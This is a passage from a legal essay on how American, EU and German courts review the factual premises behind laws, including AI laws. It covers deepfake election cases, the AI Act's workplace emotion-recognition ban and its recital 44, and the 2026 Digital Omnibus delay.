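
In 1994 the Supreme Court settled on intermediate scrutiny, but four justices thought the government had not yet supplied enough evidence, and the case went back to the trial court. The parties spent another 18 months on the facts, and by the Court's account the record grew to tens of thousands of pages. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), five justices upheld the law. They held that judges had only to make sure Congress had "drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence", in the words of the Court's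 summary.

Substantial evidence means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would reject it. This is more than Stone required in 1938, because the government has to produce actual evidence. A legislature that relied only on invented journal articles, like those in South Africa's draft AI policy, would fail the test, but one that heard only one side's experts might pass.

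The justices also considered evidence that the government gathered after the law passed. Judges should want the newest evidence if they are checking the premise itself, especially about a technology that changes every year, but later evidence is irrelevant if they are checking how carefully Congress reasoned. Considering it also lets legislators vote first and look for support afterwards. O'Connor (1997), writing for the four dissenters, accused the majority of showing Congress unwarranted deference and of accepting untested assumptions in place of evidence.

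The Supreme Court extended this deference to national security in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In April 2024 Congress gave the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American operations or lose the services that kept them running. Congress relied on a forecast about China and on claims about the technology. The claims about the technology were strong. TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, which could include a user's whole contact list, and so information about people who had never used the app. The government also said that ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to China to train its recommendation algorithm, and that outsiders would struggle to monitor what it sent.

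TikTok instead disputed Congress's forecast, arguing that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting such information. The justices answered that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, and even more respect when national security is involved and information is hard to obtain. Congress needed only a reasonable inference that China might use ByteDance to obtain the data, whether or not it had already done so.

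The government had also filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers weren't allowed to see, but the justices said they had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that decision and pointed out that the Court had two weeks after the last written arguments to decide a case affecting 170 million people. The justices had hurried to meet the law's deadline, but three days after the ruling President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.

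The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) notes that courts may examine laws restricting speech more rigorously when Congress can't cite national security or foreign affairs. Sponsors of AI bills often cite both, so courts are likely to be more lenient with their forecasts about what AI will let a hostile government do than with forecasts about, say, what a chatbot will do to schoolchildren, even where the evidence is equally thin.

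### False findings in a valid law

In 2003 Congress banned an abortion method that some doctors use in the second trimester. Its medical name is intact dilation and evacuation, but the Act calls it "partial-birth abortion". The Act had an exception to save the woman's life but none to protect her health. Congress enacted findings that no medical school taught the method and that a medical consensus held it was never necessary. Testimony from medical experts before three federal trial judges later contradicted both findings.

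In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the government asked the Supreme Court to uphold the Partial-Birth Abortion Ban Act on Congress's findings alone. The Court refused. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that some of the findings were factually incorrect, that judges must review facts for themselves where constitutional rights are at stake, and that "uncritical deference" would be inappropriate. The Court still upheld the Act, by five votes to four. Congress had declared that doctors agreed about the banned method, but they disagreed about whether it was ever safer for the woman, and legislatures have wide discretion where medicine is uncertain.

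Ginsburg's dissent shows that the justices disagreed about who should bear the risk of medical uncertainty. In 2000 the Court had struck down a similar Nebraska law, reasoning that a division of medical opinion signals that a risk may exist. Kennedy now reasoned that the same kind of division left the legislature free to act. Better evidence about medical opinion would not have ended the disagreement, since both sides accepted that experts were divided. Disputed premises about AI will often produce the same argument, because the side with the burden of proof loses when specialists can't agree.

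Ginsburg also quoted the trial judges on how Congress gathered its facts. None of the six physicians who testified to Congress had performed the procedure, and one was not an obstetrician. The judge in New York said he had heard more evidence at trial than Congress had heard in eight years. The trials exposed a false claim of consensus much better than the hearings had, but the judges still disagreed about the medicine. The judges in Nebraska and California found that the method was sometimes the safest, while the judge in New York, who heard much of the same evidence, thought many of the doctors' reasons for it were theoretical or false.

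The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, but Kennedy's passage on findings still matters for other rights because he stated the duty to review facts in general terms.

### New facts for an old question

Judges' factual findings can also become outdated. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal law was probably unconstitutional because it punished commercial websites for showing children sexual material unless the sites took steps such as checking ages. The justices relied on a trial judge's finding that filtering software, which parents install at home, burdened adults less and might work better. That finding was already five years old, so they sent the case back for both sides to update the evidence. After a trial in 2006, the judge again found that filters were the better tool.

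In 2023 Texas passed a similar law. Websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors must check that visitors are adults, using an identity document or data such as transaction records. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas placed the Court's earlier internet cases, *Ashcroft* and *Reno*, at "the dawn of the internet age". According to Tech Policy Press' *How Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Will Change Tech Policy*, he pointed out that smartphones and laptops had since given teenagers access to huge libraries of pornographic video.

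The majority did not overrule *Ashcroft*, but it applied a weaker test. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains the reasoning. Children have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so in the majority's view Texas was directly regulating unprotected speech and burdening adults only incidentally. The law therefore faced intermediate scrutiny, which does not require a state to choose the least restrictive method. Thomas could accept that filters might be "equally or more effective" and still uphold the law. The comparison with filters had decided the 2004 case, but in 2025 no court had to determine whether age checks now work better than filters.

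Thomas's account of the change was also selective. EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the law, objects that the growth of the internet has multiplied both the number of children who can reach pornography and the number of adults burdened by age checks. According to Tech Policy Press, the majority called age verification a "modest burden" and reasoned that the companies doing the checks have every incentive to protect users' privacy. That is a prediction about corporate behaviour, and companies with the same incentive regularly lose customers' data. Justice Samuel Alito replied, "There have been hacks of everything," when a lawyer raised this risk at oral argument.

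Justice Elena Kagan's dissent offered a better way to handle new facts. She denied that the internet had changed too much for the Court to follow its precedents, but thought the Texas law might well pass strict scrutiny. Texas would have had to show that age checks protect children in ways that current filters do not. Her approach would have kept the precedent and applied it to new evidence. The majority decided the case without that evidence, so a future court will have little to compare when the technology changes again.

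### Who should judge the facts

Legal scholars have argued for decades about how far judges should trust a legislature's facts. Neal Devins's *Congressional Factfinding and the Scope of Judicial Review* (2001) argues that judges should consider Congress's incentives when deciding how much to defer. Congress has more staff and money than any court, but its members may have little reason to use them to get the facts right, particularly when a vote is mostly symbolic. The argument fits Ohio's nonsentience bill well, because a legislator gains nothing by calling a consciousness researcher to testify. But it is hard to apply, because judges would have to assess the sincerity of another branch of government. They could ask a narrower question, such as whether anyone with relevant experience testified, which is roughly what the trial judges did in *Carhart*.

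In *Judging Facts Like Law* (2008), John McGinnis and Charles Mulaney argue that courts should give Congress's factual findings no deference in constitutional cases. Judges already decide for themselves what the Constitution means, and a factual error can change the result as surely as a misreading can. If Congress could settle the facts, it could often settle the case. This is a strong argument against giving Congress that power, but a weaker argument that courts would be more accurate, because the Supreme Court also makes factual mistakes, and those are even harder to correct.

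In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), for instance, Justice Kennedy wrote that estimates of reoffending by untreated sex offenders ran as high as 80 percent. Ira and Tara Ellman's *"Frightening and High"* (2015) traced the number to a 1986 magazine article that gave no evidence for it. By then lower courts and government lawyers had repeated it for years. Allison Orr Larsen's *Confronting Supreme Court Fact Finding* (2012) showed that the justices routinely support factual claims with material they have found themselves, which neither side has had a chance to test. Congress can amend its own finding by ordinary vote, but it may be unable to override a constitutional ruling that rests on a false fact, and lower courts may feel bound by that fact.

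In *Rethinking Judicial Deference to Legislative Fact-Finding* (2009), Caitlin Borgmann argued that judges should review the facts independently when a law restricts a fundamental right, and defer to the legislature on ordinary regulation. William Araiza, in *Deference to Congressional Fact-Finding in Rights-Enforcing and Rights-Limiting Legislation* (2013), saw more reason to defer when Congress enforces rights than when it limits them. The Supreme Court has come close to reversing Araiza's approach. In *Shelby County* it gave little weight to a long record behind a law that protected voters, and in *Carhart* it upheld a law limiting a right after rejecting the findings behind it.

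Borgmann's rule is the most workable of these, because judges can usually tell whether a law restricts speech or voting more easily than they can tell why legislators voted for it. Its weakness is clear in *Paxton*, where the justices disagreed about whether the law restricted protected speech directly or only incidentally, and the answer determined how closely they examined the facts. Her rule also would not apply to most technical premises in AI law. For example, the premise that a human reviewer will catch a lender's errors may be false, but a rule for lenders seldom restricts anyone's fundamental rights.

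### Deepfakes on trial

Laws on election deepfakes restrict speech, and they have given courts their first real chance to test factual claims about AI. Hawaii's Act 191 banned people from recklessly distributing deceptive AI-made election advertisements that risked harming a candidate or changing votes. The ban applied from February to the general election in even-numbered years. A label could make an advertisement lawful, but in a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged the law in court.

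Judge Shanlyn Park struck the Act down in January 2026 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* quotes at length. She applied strict scrutiny, so the state had to prove that less restrictive methods would not be enough. The main alternative was counter-speech, or replies that expose the fake. The state's expert said that political deepfakes are realistic and memorable, and spread too fast for replies to catch up. The Babylon Bee's expert answered that this is equally true of written misinformation, and cited studies showing that crowd-sourced fact checks reduce its spread.

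Park acknowledged the competing evidence and found counter-speech "a viable, less restrictive alternative". In that passage she doesn't explain why she preferred one expert, and the evidence was more evenly balanced than her conclusion suggests. If written lies also spread faster than their corrections, counter-speech may work badly against both. Research on crowd-sourced notes is also mixed. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced the notes, probably because the notes arrived too late. A court that deferred to Hawaii's legislature under *Turner* could have accepted the state's premise on the same testimony.

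The state's case was weaker on the other alternatives. Both experts agreed that teaching people to recognise political deepfakes would help, and the state's expert objected mainly to the cost. Park responded by citing a Supreme Court rule that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". The state also offered no evidence that its existing laws on defamation and election fraud were inadequate, and nothing in the Act's legislative history showed that legislators had considered alternatives. A legislature can avoid these failures by gathering evidence. More evidence would not have cured Park's separate objection that the standard of recklessly risking harm to a candidate's prospects was too vague to follow.

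In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged Minnesota's ban on deepfakes intended to influence elections. The state submitted an expert declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. He had used GPT-4o to help draft it, and the model had inserted references to articles that don't exist. The challengers' lawyers couldn't find the articles and told the court. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one.

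The opposing lawyers in Minnesota were paid to check the references, unlike the officials who passed South Africa's draft policy. But when the court excluded the declaration, it excluded the expert's sound points along with the fake references. The expert, Hancock, stood by his conclusions, and the fake references did not prove them false.

The exclusion didn't decide the case either, because Provinzino refused to block the law for reasons unrelated to how deepfakes affect voters. Kohls labelled his videos as parody, so he faced no real threat of prosecution. Franson waited more than a year after the law took effect to ask for an emergency order, which suggested that she was in no urgent danger. The ruling in *X.AI v. Ellison* (2026), a later suit against Minnesota's attorney general, also depended on delay and harm, and the court never addressed the facts.

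Kohls did better in California, where he challenged two laws passed in September 2024, soon after his parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice had spread widely. One of the laws contained a finding that voters would not know which images, audio or video they could trust. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked that law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that fear of manipulated media might be justified, but held that the law restricted far too much satire and criticism. He struck down the other law, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive content, because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Proving the finding true would not have saved either law.

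### Premises that judges never examine

Even when judges examine the facts, they mostly see what the parties choose to show them. Each side hires experts who support its case. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert but seldom does, and neither side has much reason to ask for one if it already expects to win. The state has more resources than a satirist who challenges its law, but not more than a large AI company. A court could therefore reject a technical premise because a state attorney general's office ran out of time or money to defend it. Other courts may then follow the ruling without hearing evidence themselves.

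Timing also makes forecasts about a law hard to test. Most challenges to AI laws begin with a request for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the case continues. Judges decide these requests quickly, often on written declarations with no live witnesses, and may deny them because the challenger waited too long. But a challenger who sues early has no evidence of how the law works in practice. Legislators can also change the law before anyone rules, as Colorado's did after xAI sued over the state's first AI Act. Waiting for better evidence can take years. In *Ashcroft*, the trial judge heard up-to-date testimony about filters eight years after Congress passed the law and only months before the iPhone came out.

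Standing rules limit which premises a court can review. In federal court, a plaintiff has to show an actual or threatened injury that the law causes. A nonsentience clause like Ohio's would injure hardly anyone. It imposes no duty, the company that owns an AI system loses nothing when the state declares the system unfeeling, and the system cannot sue. A judge can therefore almost never correct a mistaken enacted finding that has no duty attached. Such a finding may still influence judges who read it for background, as the "no recourse" finding did in Illinois.

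American courts can correct some technical premises that make AI laws too strict but almost none that make them too weak, largely because the people with standing are nearly always those whom a law burdens. A developer can sue because a threshold covers its model, and a publisher can sue because a deepfake ban covers its jokes. Nobody can ordinarily sue because a threshold is too high to cover a dangerous model, or because a legislature relied on human reviewers who don't notice errors. An applicant who is denied a loan because a reviewer missed an error can sue the bank under whatever law protects borrowers, but can't sue the legislature for believing review would work. Even if someone had standing, Stone's rule that a legislature may address part of a problem would defeat most such complaints.

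## Recitals and the review of facts in European law

EU legislators have to give reasons for their laws, whereas Congress does not, and under *Carolene* the lack of an explanation does little to weaken a law in court. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that "legal acts shall state the reasons on which they are based", and a court can annul an act that lacks them. Drafters state these reasons in recitals, so a European law on technology usually includes some of its technical premises, where readers can find and dispute them.

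### The force of a recital

EU lawmakers must give reasons for a law, but this duty does not require the reasons to be correct. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats a missing reason as a procedural defect, but it treats a claim that a reason is mistaken as a challenge to the law's substance, which succeeds much less often. Nobody can ask the Court to annul a false recital by itself, because only a law's articles have legal effects.

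The leading case on the limits of recitals is *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), in which the Court of Justice held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and can't justify departing from the provisions that follow it. The case arose from criminal charges against three people in Sweden over cattle breeding. The Court had to decide whether EU law allowed the Swedish rules, and one possible basis for them was a passage in the preamble to a directive.

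Recitals have much more influence when an article is open to more than one reading, because judges then look for the article's purpose, which legislators state in the recitals. Negotiators know this, and although the EU institutions' drafting guide says that recitals should not contain "normative provisions or political exhortations", a sentence that can't win agreement as an article can often survive as a recital. Maarten den Heijer and two colleagues criticise such drafting in *On the Use and Misuse of Recitals in European Union Law* (2019).

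The best-known example is the right to an explanation of an automated decision. The European Parliament wanted the GDPR to include this right in the article on automated decisions. In the final text, Article 22 gives people the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision, but the explanation appears only in recital 71, a compromise that let the negotiators finish the law. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded in a 2017 paper that the GDPR therefore created no such right. Other scholars found one in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice agreed with them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025, almost nine years after the GDPR was adopted.

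Recitals are also meant to persuade. *Argumentative patterns in the European Union directives* (2017), a study centred on the consumer rights directive, treats preambles as arguments to convince national governments to carry out the law. Drafters trying to persuade have a reason to include every argument that might help, even those the rule doesn't need, and the AI Act's recital on emotion recognition reads as if its drafters did that.

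### Recital 44 and emotion recognition

Emotion recognition systems are meant to tell what people feel from their faces, voices or movements. Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines them as systems "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission published its guidelines two days after the ban took effect. They were not available in all official languages until 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

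*Recital 44* gives the legislators' reasons for the ban. It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of AI systems that infer emotions, whose shortcomings include limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It gives these shortcomings as the reason the systems may discriminate and can intrude on people's rights. It adds that employers and schools have power over the people they would be watching, which could lead to unfair treatment, and it bases the ban on these risks.

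Of the three scientific complaints, low reliability means that people who feel the same emotion don't show it in the same way. Low specificity means that the same expression can accompany different emotions. Low generalisability means that a pattern found in one culture or setting doesn't hold in another. The Commission's guidelines cite *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. According to Barrett, people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry.

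Suppose a camera monitors 1,000 employees, 50 of whom are angry, and flags everyone who scowls. If 30 percent of the angry employees scowl, the camera flags 15 of them and misses 35. If 5 percent of the other 950 also scowl, because they are concentrating or the light is bright, it flags about 48 people who aren't angry. Fewer than one in four of those flagged are angry, and a better camera wouldn't help, because this one already detects every scowl.

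The concern about the science was reasonable when the legislators voted. But the conclusion after the first "therefore" follows only in part. A system that misreads some groups more than others will discriminate, but a system can be intrusive without making errors. One that always detected when an employee was angry with the manager would be far more intrusive than one that was often wrong.

The ban's scope is better evidence of which premise it depends on. If legislators had banned these systems because they don't work, they would have had no reason to limit the ban to workplaces and schools. In other settings, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk and allows it under conditions. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a call centre, which may use voice analysis to detect anger in its customers but not in its staff.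 The software could be identical, and equally inaccurate, in both cases, but the company can dismiss its staff.

The exceptions also suggest that the worry is intrusion. Protecting someone's life can justify more intrusion, so a safety exception makes sense on that basis, but it would make little sense if the worry were that the tools don't work. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. An employer can't monitor stress in general or look for burnout, though it may detect high stress in someone working with dangerous machines if it uses the data for nothing else.

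The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also identifies unequal power as the main reason for the ban. It compares the ban with a 2022 decision in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, partly because employees are in a subordinate position.

The harm premise doesn't explain the whole scope either. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to biometric data, so it covers software that infers anger from how an employee types but not from what the employee writes. An employer could have a language model read every email and rank staff by resentment. The employer's power is the same in both cases, and reading the emails may well be more accurate and more intrusive than analysing typing. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit from the definition in Article 3(39), which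 covers a slightly different term, and argues that the rules on emotion recognition should be consistent. The guidelines don't bind courts, which could read the article more broadly.

Recitals have also settled other questions about what the ban covers. The article mentions only inferring emotions, but the Commission extends it to identifying them, partly because recital 44 does. Cameras that detect a tired driver are lawful because recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign. The Commission's guidelines include them, while the Future of Privacy Forum argues that the article leaves them out. Recital 44 supports both readings, because its sentence about harm refers to "emotions or intentions" and its sentence announcing the ban refers only to an "emotional state".

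### If the technology improved

Suppose a developer combined faces, voices and context well enough to read people's moods correctly almost every time, in every culture. The first sentence of recital 44 would be out of date. The risk of discrimination would shrink, but the intrusion would grow and the employer's power would stay the same. The ban would remain in force, since nothing in the article refers to accuracy, and the harm premise would probably be enough to justify it in court. The two premises are therefore alternative grounds for the ban, although the recital presents one as leading to the other.

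The practical danger is that a company with an accurate product could tell legislators that their first reason for the ban no longer applies, and ask them to lift it. The Genetic Literacy Project's *EU poised to crack down on AI 'emotion recognition' capability, fearing abuse* (2023) already argues that most criticism of the technology is misguided and ignores potential benefits. Legislators could have prepared for this by adding a sentence to the recital saying that the ban at work and school would be justified even if the systems were accurate. Their allies had made the scientific and rights arguments separately. EPIC, an American privacy group, told the Dutch data protection authority that the systems lack scientific support and that they violate fundamental rights.

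Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, argues that legislators who doubted the science so seriously should have banned much more, and calls the narrow ban a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle. His objection is strongest for police and border officials, who also have power over the people they assess. The legislators' answer is that high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. If recital 44 is right about the science, few emotion recognition systems should be able to meet that requirement, so applying it seriously would come close to a ban. But that relies on regulators to test systems that the legislators could have banned.

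Lasser-Chere and colleagues object to the verb "infer". They argue that it assumes a face or voice corresponds to a definite inner emotion that a machine could in principle detect, so the Act directs regulators towards better accuracy when the whole idea is mistaken. This is a good criticism of recital 44, but a weaker one of the definition, which covers any system built "for the purpose of" inferring emotions, whether or not it works. They also say that the Act allows emotion recognition wherever the accuracy objection can be overcome, citing the medical and safety exceptions, but the article containing those exceptions sets no accuracy condition for them.

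### Manifest error

To ask the EU courts to annul a law that it thinks rests on a mistake, a company must normally first show that the law affects it individually, and not merely as one of a class. Otherwise it has to sue in a national court, which can refer the question of the law's validity to the Court of Justice. Member states can ask for annulment without showing that a law affects them individually.

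Afton Chemical, a British company, used the indirect route. It made MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese that raises octane levels. In 2009 the EU limited MMT in petrol to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, and required a label at the pump. Afton argued that the limit rested on a scientific mistake. In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the Court of Justice set out its test for complex technical facts. Judges may not substitute their own assessment for the legislature's, and can intervene only if the legislature made a manifest error, misused its powers or plainly exceeded its discretion. That discretion extends, to some degree, to finding the basic facts.

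Afton had a respectable case. The Commission's impact assessment had proposed neither a ban nor a limit. A parliamentary committee had called for a ban, saying MMT was very damaging to the environment but giving no scientific basis. Afton asked the institutions for the evidence they had used, but the documents they sent contained no scientific information on the risks of MMT. Parliament replied in court that the committee had held a workshop at which Afton spoke, and had considered a study for the car industry. The Council cited other studies. The judges noted that these documents were public and concluded that nobody could say the legislature had ignored them. This was generous to the legislature, since the studies being public did not show that any legislator had read them.

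No public body had assessed MMT's effects on health, and the results of industry studies depended on whether carmakers or MMT producers had done them. The judges held that, under the precautionary principle, the legislature could act on serious doubts without waiting for proof. Afton also objected that the figures of 6 and 2 milligrams were not based on any evidence. The judges answered that nobody could have the information needed to fix the right level while the nature of the harm was uncertain. They gave weight to the limit being temporary, pending a test method that the Commission had to develop, and open to revision afterwards.

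A developer who challenged the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations as arbitrary would probably lose too. In recital 111, the legislators gave a reason for using training compute, the danger is uncertain, and the Commission can change the figure. A round number is not evidence of a manifest error under this test.

The judges do insist that the legislature show its work. In 2004 the Council replaced the EU's support for cotton farmers with a scheme that paid 35 percent of the old aid for growing cotton. The rest went to farmers whatever they grew. The stated aim was to keep cotton profitable enough for farmers to go on growing it, and Spain, which didn't believe the figures, sued. The Commission's table, as the Court of Justice set it out in Spain v Council, gave a farmer's income per hectare as €750 from selling cotton and €1,039 in aid, or €1,789 in all. Production costs were €1,045, so

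1,789 − 1,045 = €744 profit per hectare.

Durum wheat would bring €334 and maize €914, so cotton looked viable. But the Commission had left the labour of farmers and their families out of the costs, because the figures varied too much between regions and were hard to divide among crops. Spain put total costs, including that labour, at no less than €1,862, which would turn the profit into a loss of about €73.

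The judges held that the institutions must be able to show that they considered all the relevant facts, and that the relevance of labour costs was "scarcely deniable". They didn't decide whose figure was right. The institutions had also failed to examine the effect on ginning plants, which process cotton and have to be near the fields because raw cotton can't travel far. As *The Court of Justice annuls the new support scheme for cotton* (2006) explains, the judges annulled the scheme but kept it in effect until the Council adopted a new one, since farmers were already planning around it.

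Spain won because the Commission had left something out. The same argument would fail against the AI Act's premise about human overseers, because the drafters can point to Article 14 to show that they considered automation bias. The judges would be very unlikely to examine whether the article's remedy works.

Challenges to the substance of a technical judgment seldom succeed. One successful challenge concerned the Commission's classification of a coal-tar product as dangerous to aquatic life. Fieldfisher's *EU court partially annuls classification of coal tar pitch* reports that the Commission had assumed that all of the product would dissolve in water, although scientific findings it relied on elsewhere undermined this. The law firm believed that this was the first clear finding of a manifest error in a chemicals case. The authorities had almost always won earlier challenges. Lexgo's *The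 Court of Justice dismisses the appeal brought by the Commission* reports that the ruling survived an appeal.

Judges can correct a mistake most easily when they can check it without choosing between scientists. A paper from EUFJE, a forum of European judges who deal with environmental law, contrasts *Afton* with a case about emissions permits, where the formula and data were known and a court could check the calculation. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* finds that challenges based on the precautionary principle have had mixed results, and that judges let the legislature decide many questions about how to assess risk.

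### Facts at adoption and facts since

Judges normally assess an EU law on the facts as they stood when the legislature adopted it. In the cotton case, the Court of Justice said that a forecast is open to criticism only if it appears "manifestly incorrect" on the information available at that time. This is fair to legislators, who can't use information that doesn't exist yet, but it also shields outdated premises from challenge. Recital 111 was true in 2024, so under this rule later improvements in training methods can't make the threshold unlawful. American judges have sometimes been willing to treat a law as no longer valid when the facts behind it have changed, as in *Chastleton* and *Milnot*.

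In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow*, a 2006 case about culling cattle to control BSE, the Court of Justice held that the EU institutions should amend the rules if new information changes the understanding of a risk. It singled out the Commission, which has the power to propose legislation, but set no deadline.

The Court went further in a case about privacy. In 2000 the Commission found that the United States adequately protected personal data that companies sent there under a scheme called Safe Harbour. American companies joined by declaring that they would follow a set of privacy principles. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much of that data the agency could reach. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, asked the Irish data protection commissioner to stop Facebook sending his data to America. The commissioner refused, partly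 because the Commission's 2000 finding was binding.

By then the Commission doubted the finding. In November 2013 it reported that 3,246 companies had joined Safe Harbour, that many weren't following the principles, and that all the companies in the NSA's PRISM programme seemed to be members. It concluded that the scheme "cannot be maintained" as it was, but that revoking it would hurt the companies that relied on it. So it left the finding in force and opened talks with the American government. This is the same kind of entrenchment seen in Congress, except that the Commission, which knew of the problem, could have repealed the measure itself.

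In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that when the Commission has found that a third country adequately protects personal data, it must check periodically whether that finding is "still factually and legally justified", and must do so whenever evidence casts doubt on it. Judges reviewing the finding must also consider what has happened since it was made. The Court declared the Safe Harbour decision invalid (press release, *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner*, 2015).

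The ruling depended less on changed facts than its reputation suggests. The judges struck down the central provision because the Commission had not stated, in 2000, that the United States ensured adequate protection through its laws or international commitments. That missing finding of fact had been a defect from the start. The judges said they didn't need to examine the privacy principles.

*Schrems* also has limits as a model for AI law. It concerned a Commission decision about a fundamental right, which asserted that another country's protection was adequate, and that can stop being true at any time. The Court has not imposed the same periodic check on legislation in general. The route to court also affects which facts count. In September 2025 the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, upheld the Commission's latest finding on American privacy law against a direct challenge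 by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. It judged the finding on the facts of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it, so it didn't consider the Trump administration's 2025 changes to the American board overseeing surveillance.

### The German duty to watch and repair

Germany's constitutional court has developed the most explicit doctrine on how to treat outdated premises. The doctrine began with a case about a fast breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The authorities had granted the first partial construction permit in 1972 under a law that required precautions "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A neighbour sued, and a lower court doubted that parliament could leave so much undecided about such a dangerous technology.

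In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law. The judges thought its open wording protected people better than fixed technical rules would, since the required precautions would rise as knowledge improved. The AI Act's marking duty also uses open wording when it refers to the state of the art. The court added that the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine its decision if unforeseeable developments cast serious doubt on the basis for it. German lawyers call the wider principle a duty to observe and repair.

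A year later, employers challenged a law that gave workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, predicting that it would paralyse the companies. The judges accepted parliament's more optimistic forecast because it was defensible on the information available, but said that parliament would have to correct the law if the forecast proved wrong. They also distinguished three levels of review for forecasts, from a check for obvious error to a close examination of the substance. The level depended partly on how important the rights at stake were.

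The duty has rarely forced parliament to do anything. In a case decided in 1981, people living near an airport argued that the rules on aircraft noise had fallen behind the growth in jet traffic. The judges rejected the complaint and held that a challenger must show that a law which was once valid has obviously become unacceptable, and that parliament has done nothing or has taken plainly inadequate steps. In 1995 the court rejected a complaint that parliament had failed to lower the alcohol limit for drivers, though parliament lowered it anyway in 1998.

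The German parliament can change its mind without new facts. In 2002 it decided to phase out nuclear power by limiting how much more electricity each plant could generate, without setting closing dates. At the end of 2010 it extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, it cancelled the extension and set closing dates. The power companies objected that nothing had changed in Germany. In *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren*, its 2016 judgment, the constitutional court held that parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to leave nuclear power sooner even without new findings about the danger, although some of the companies' investments deserved compensation. Parliament had become less willing to accept the remaining risk, which was a value judgment for it to make, even though the premise that German reactors were safe enough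 had not become false.

The doctrine has been most useful where the judges specified what parliament had to observe. In 1993 they allowed parliament to rely on compulsory counselling instead of punishment for abortion, accepting its forecast that counselling would protect the unborn at least as well. But they required parliament to watch the results and make sure someone collected reliable statistics, since without these it couldn't know if the forecast had failed. A similar order about human oversight of AI would require a legislature to count how many wrong decisions reviewers catch and how many they let through, which the AI Act doesn't require anyone to do.

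## Amendment, delay and sunset clauses

A legislature can correct a failed premise without waiting for a court ruling. In 2026 the EU rewrote parts of its AI Act and Colorado replaced its AI law, both before the provisions in question had started to apply. New York had likewise changed its RAISE Act in March, before it took effect. This timing made correction far easier than it has been with the email rule or the autodialer definition. No company had yet built its business around the old text, and with a start date a few weeks away, everyone could see what would happen, and when, if legislators did nothing.

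### The EU resets its timetable

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, lending and school admissions were to apply from 2 August 2026. Legislators wrote these duties in broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They relied on the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the terms into procedures engineers could follow, and on member states to set up authorities to enforce the duties. The timetable therefore depended on experts agreeing within two years on how to measure accuracy and robustness in fields as different as health care and policing.

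The forecast was wrong. In recital 40 of the amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council admit that the standards, the national authorities and the guidance that could have stood in for the standards were all late. They write that keeping the original date would have raised costs so much that the date was no longer justified. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

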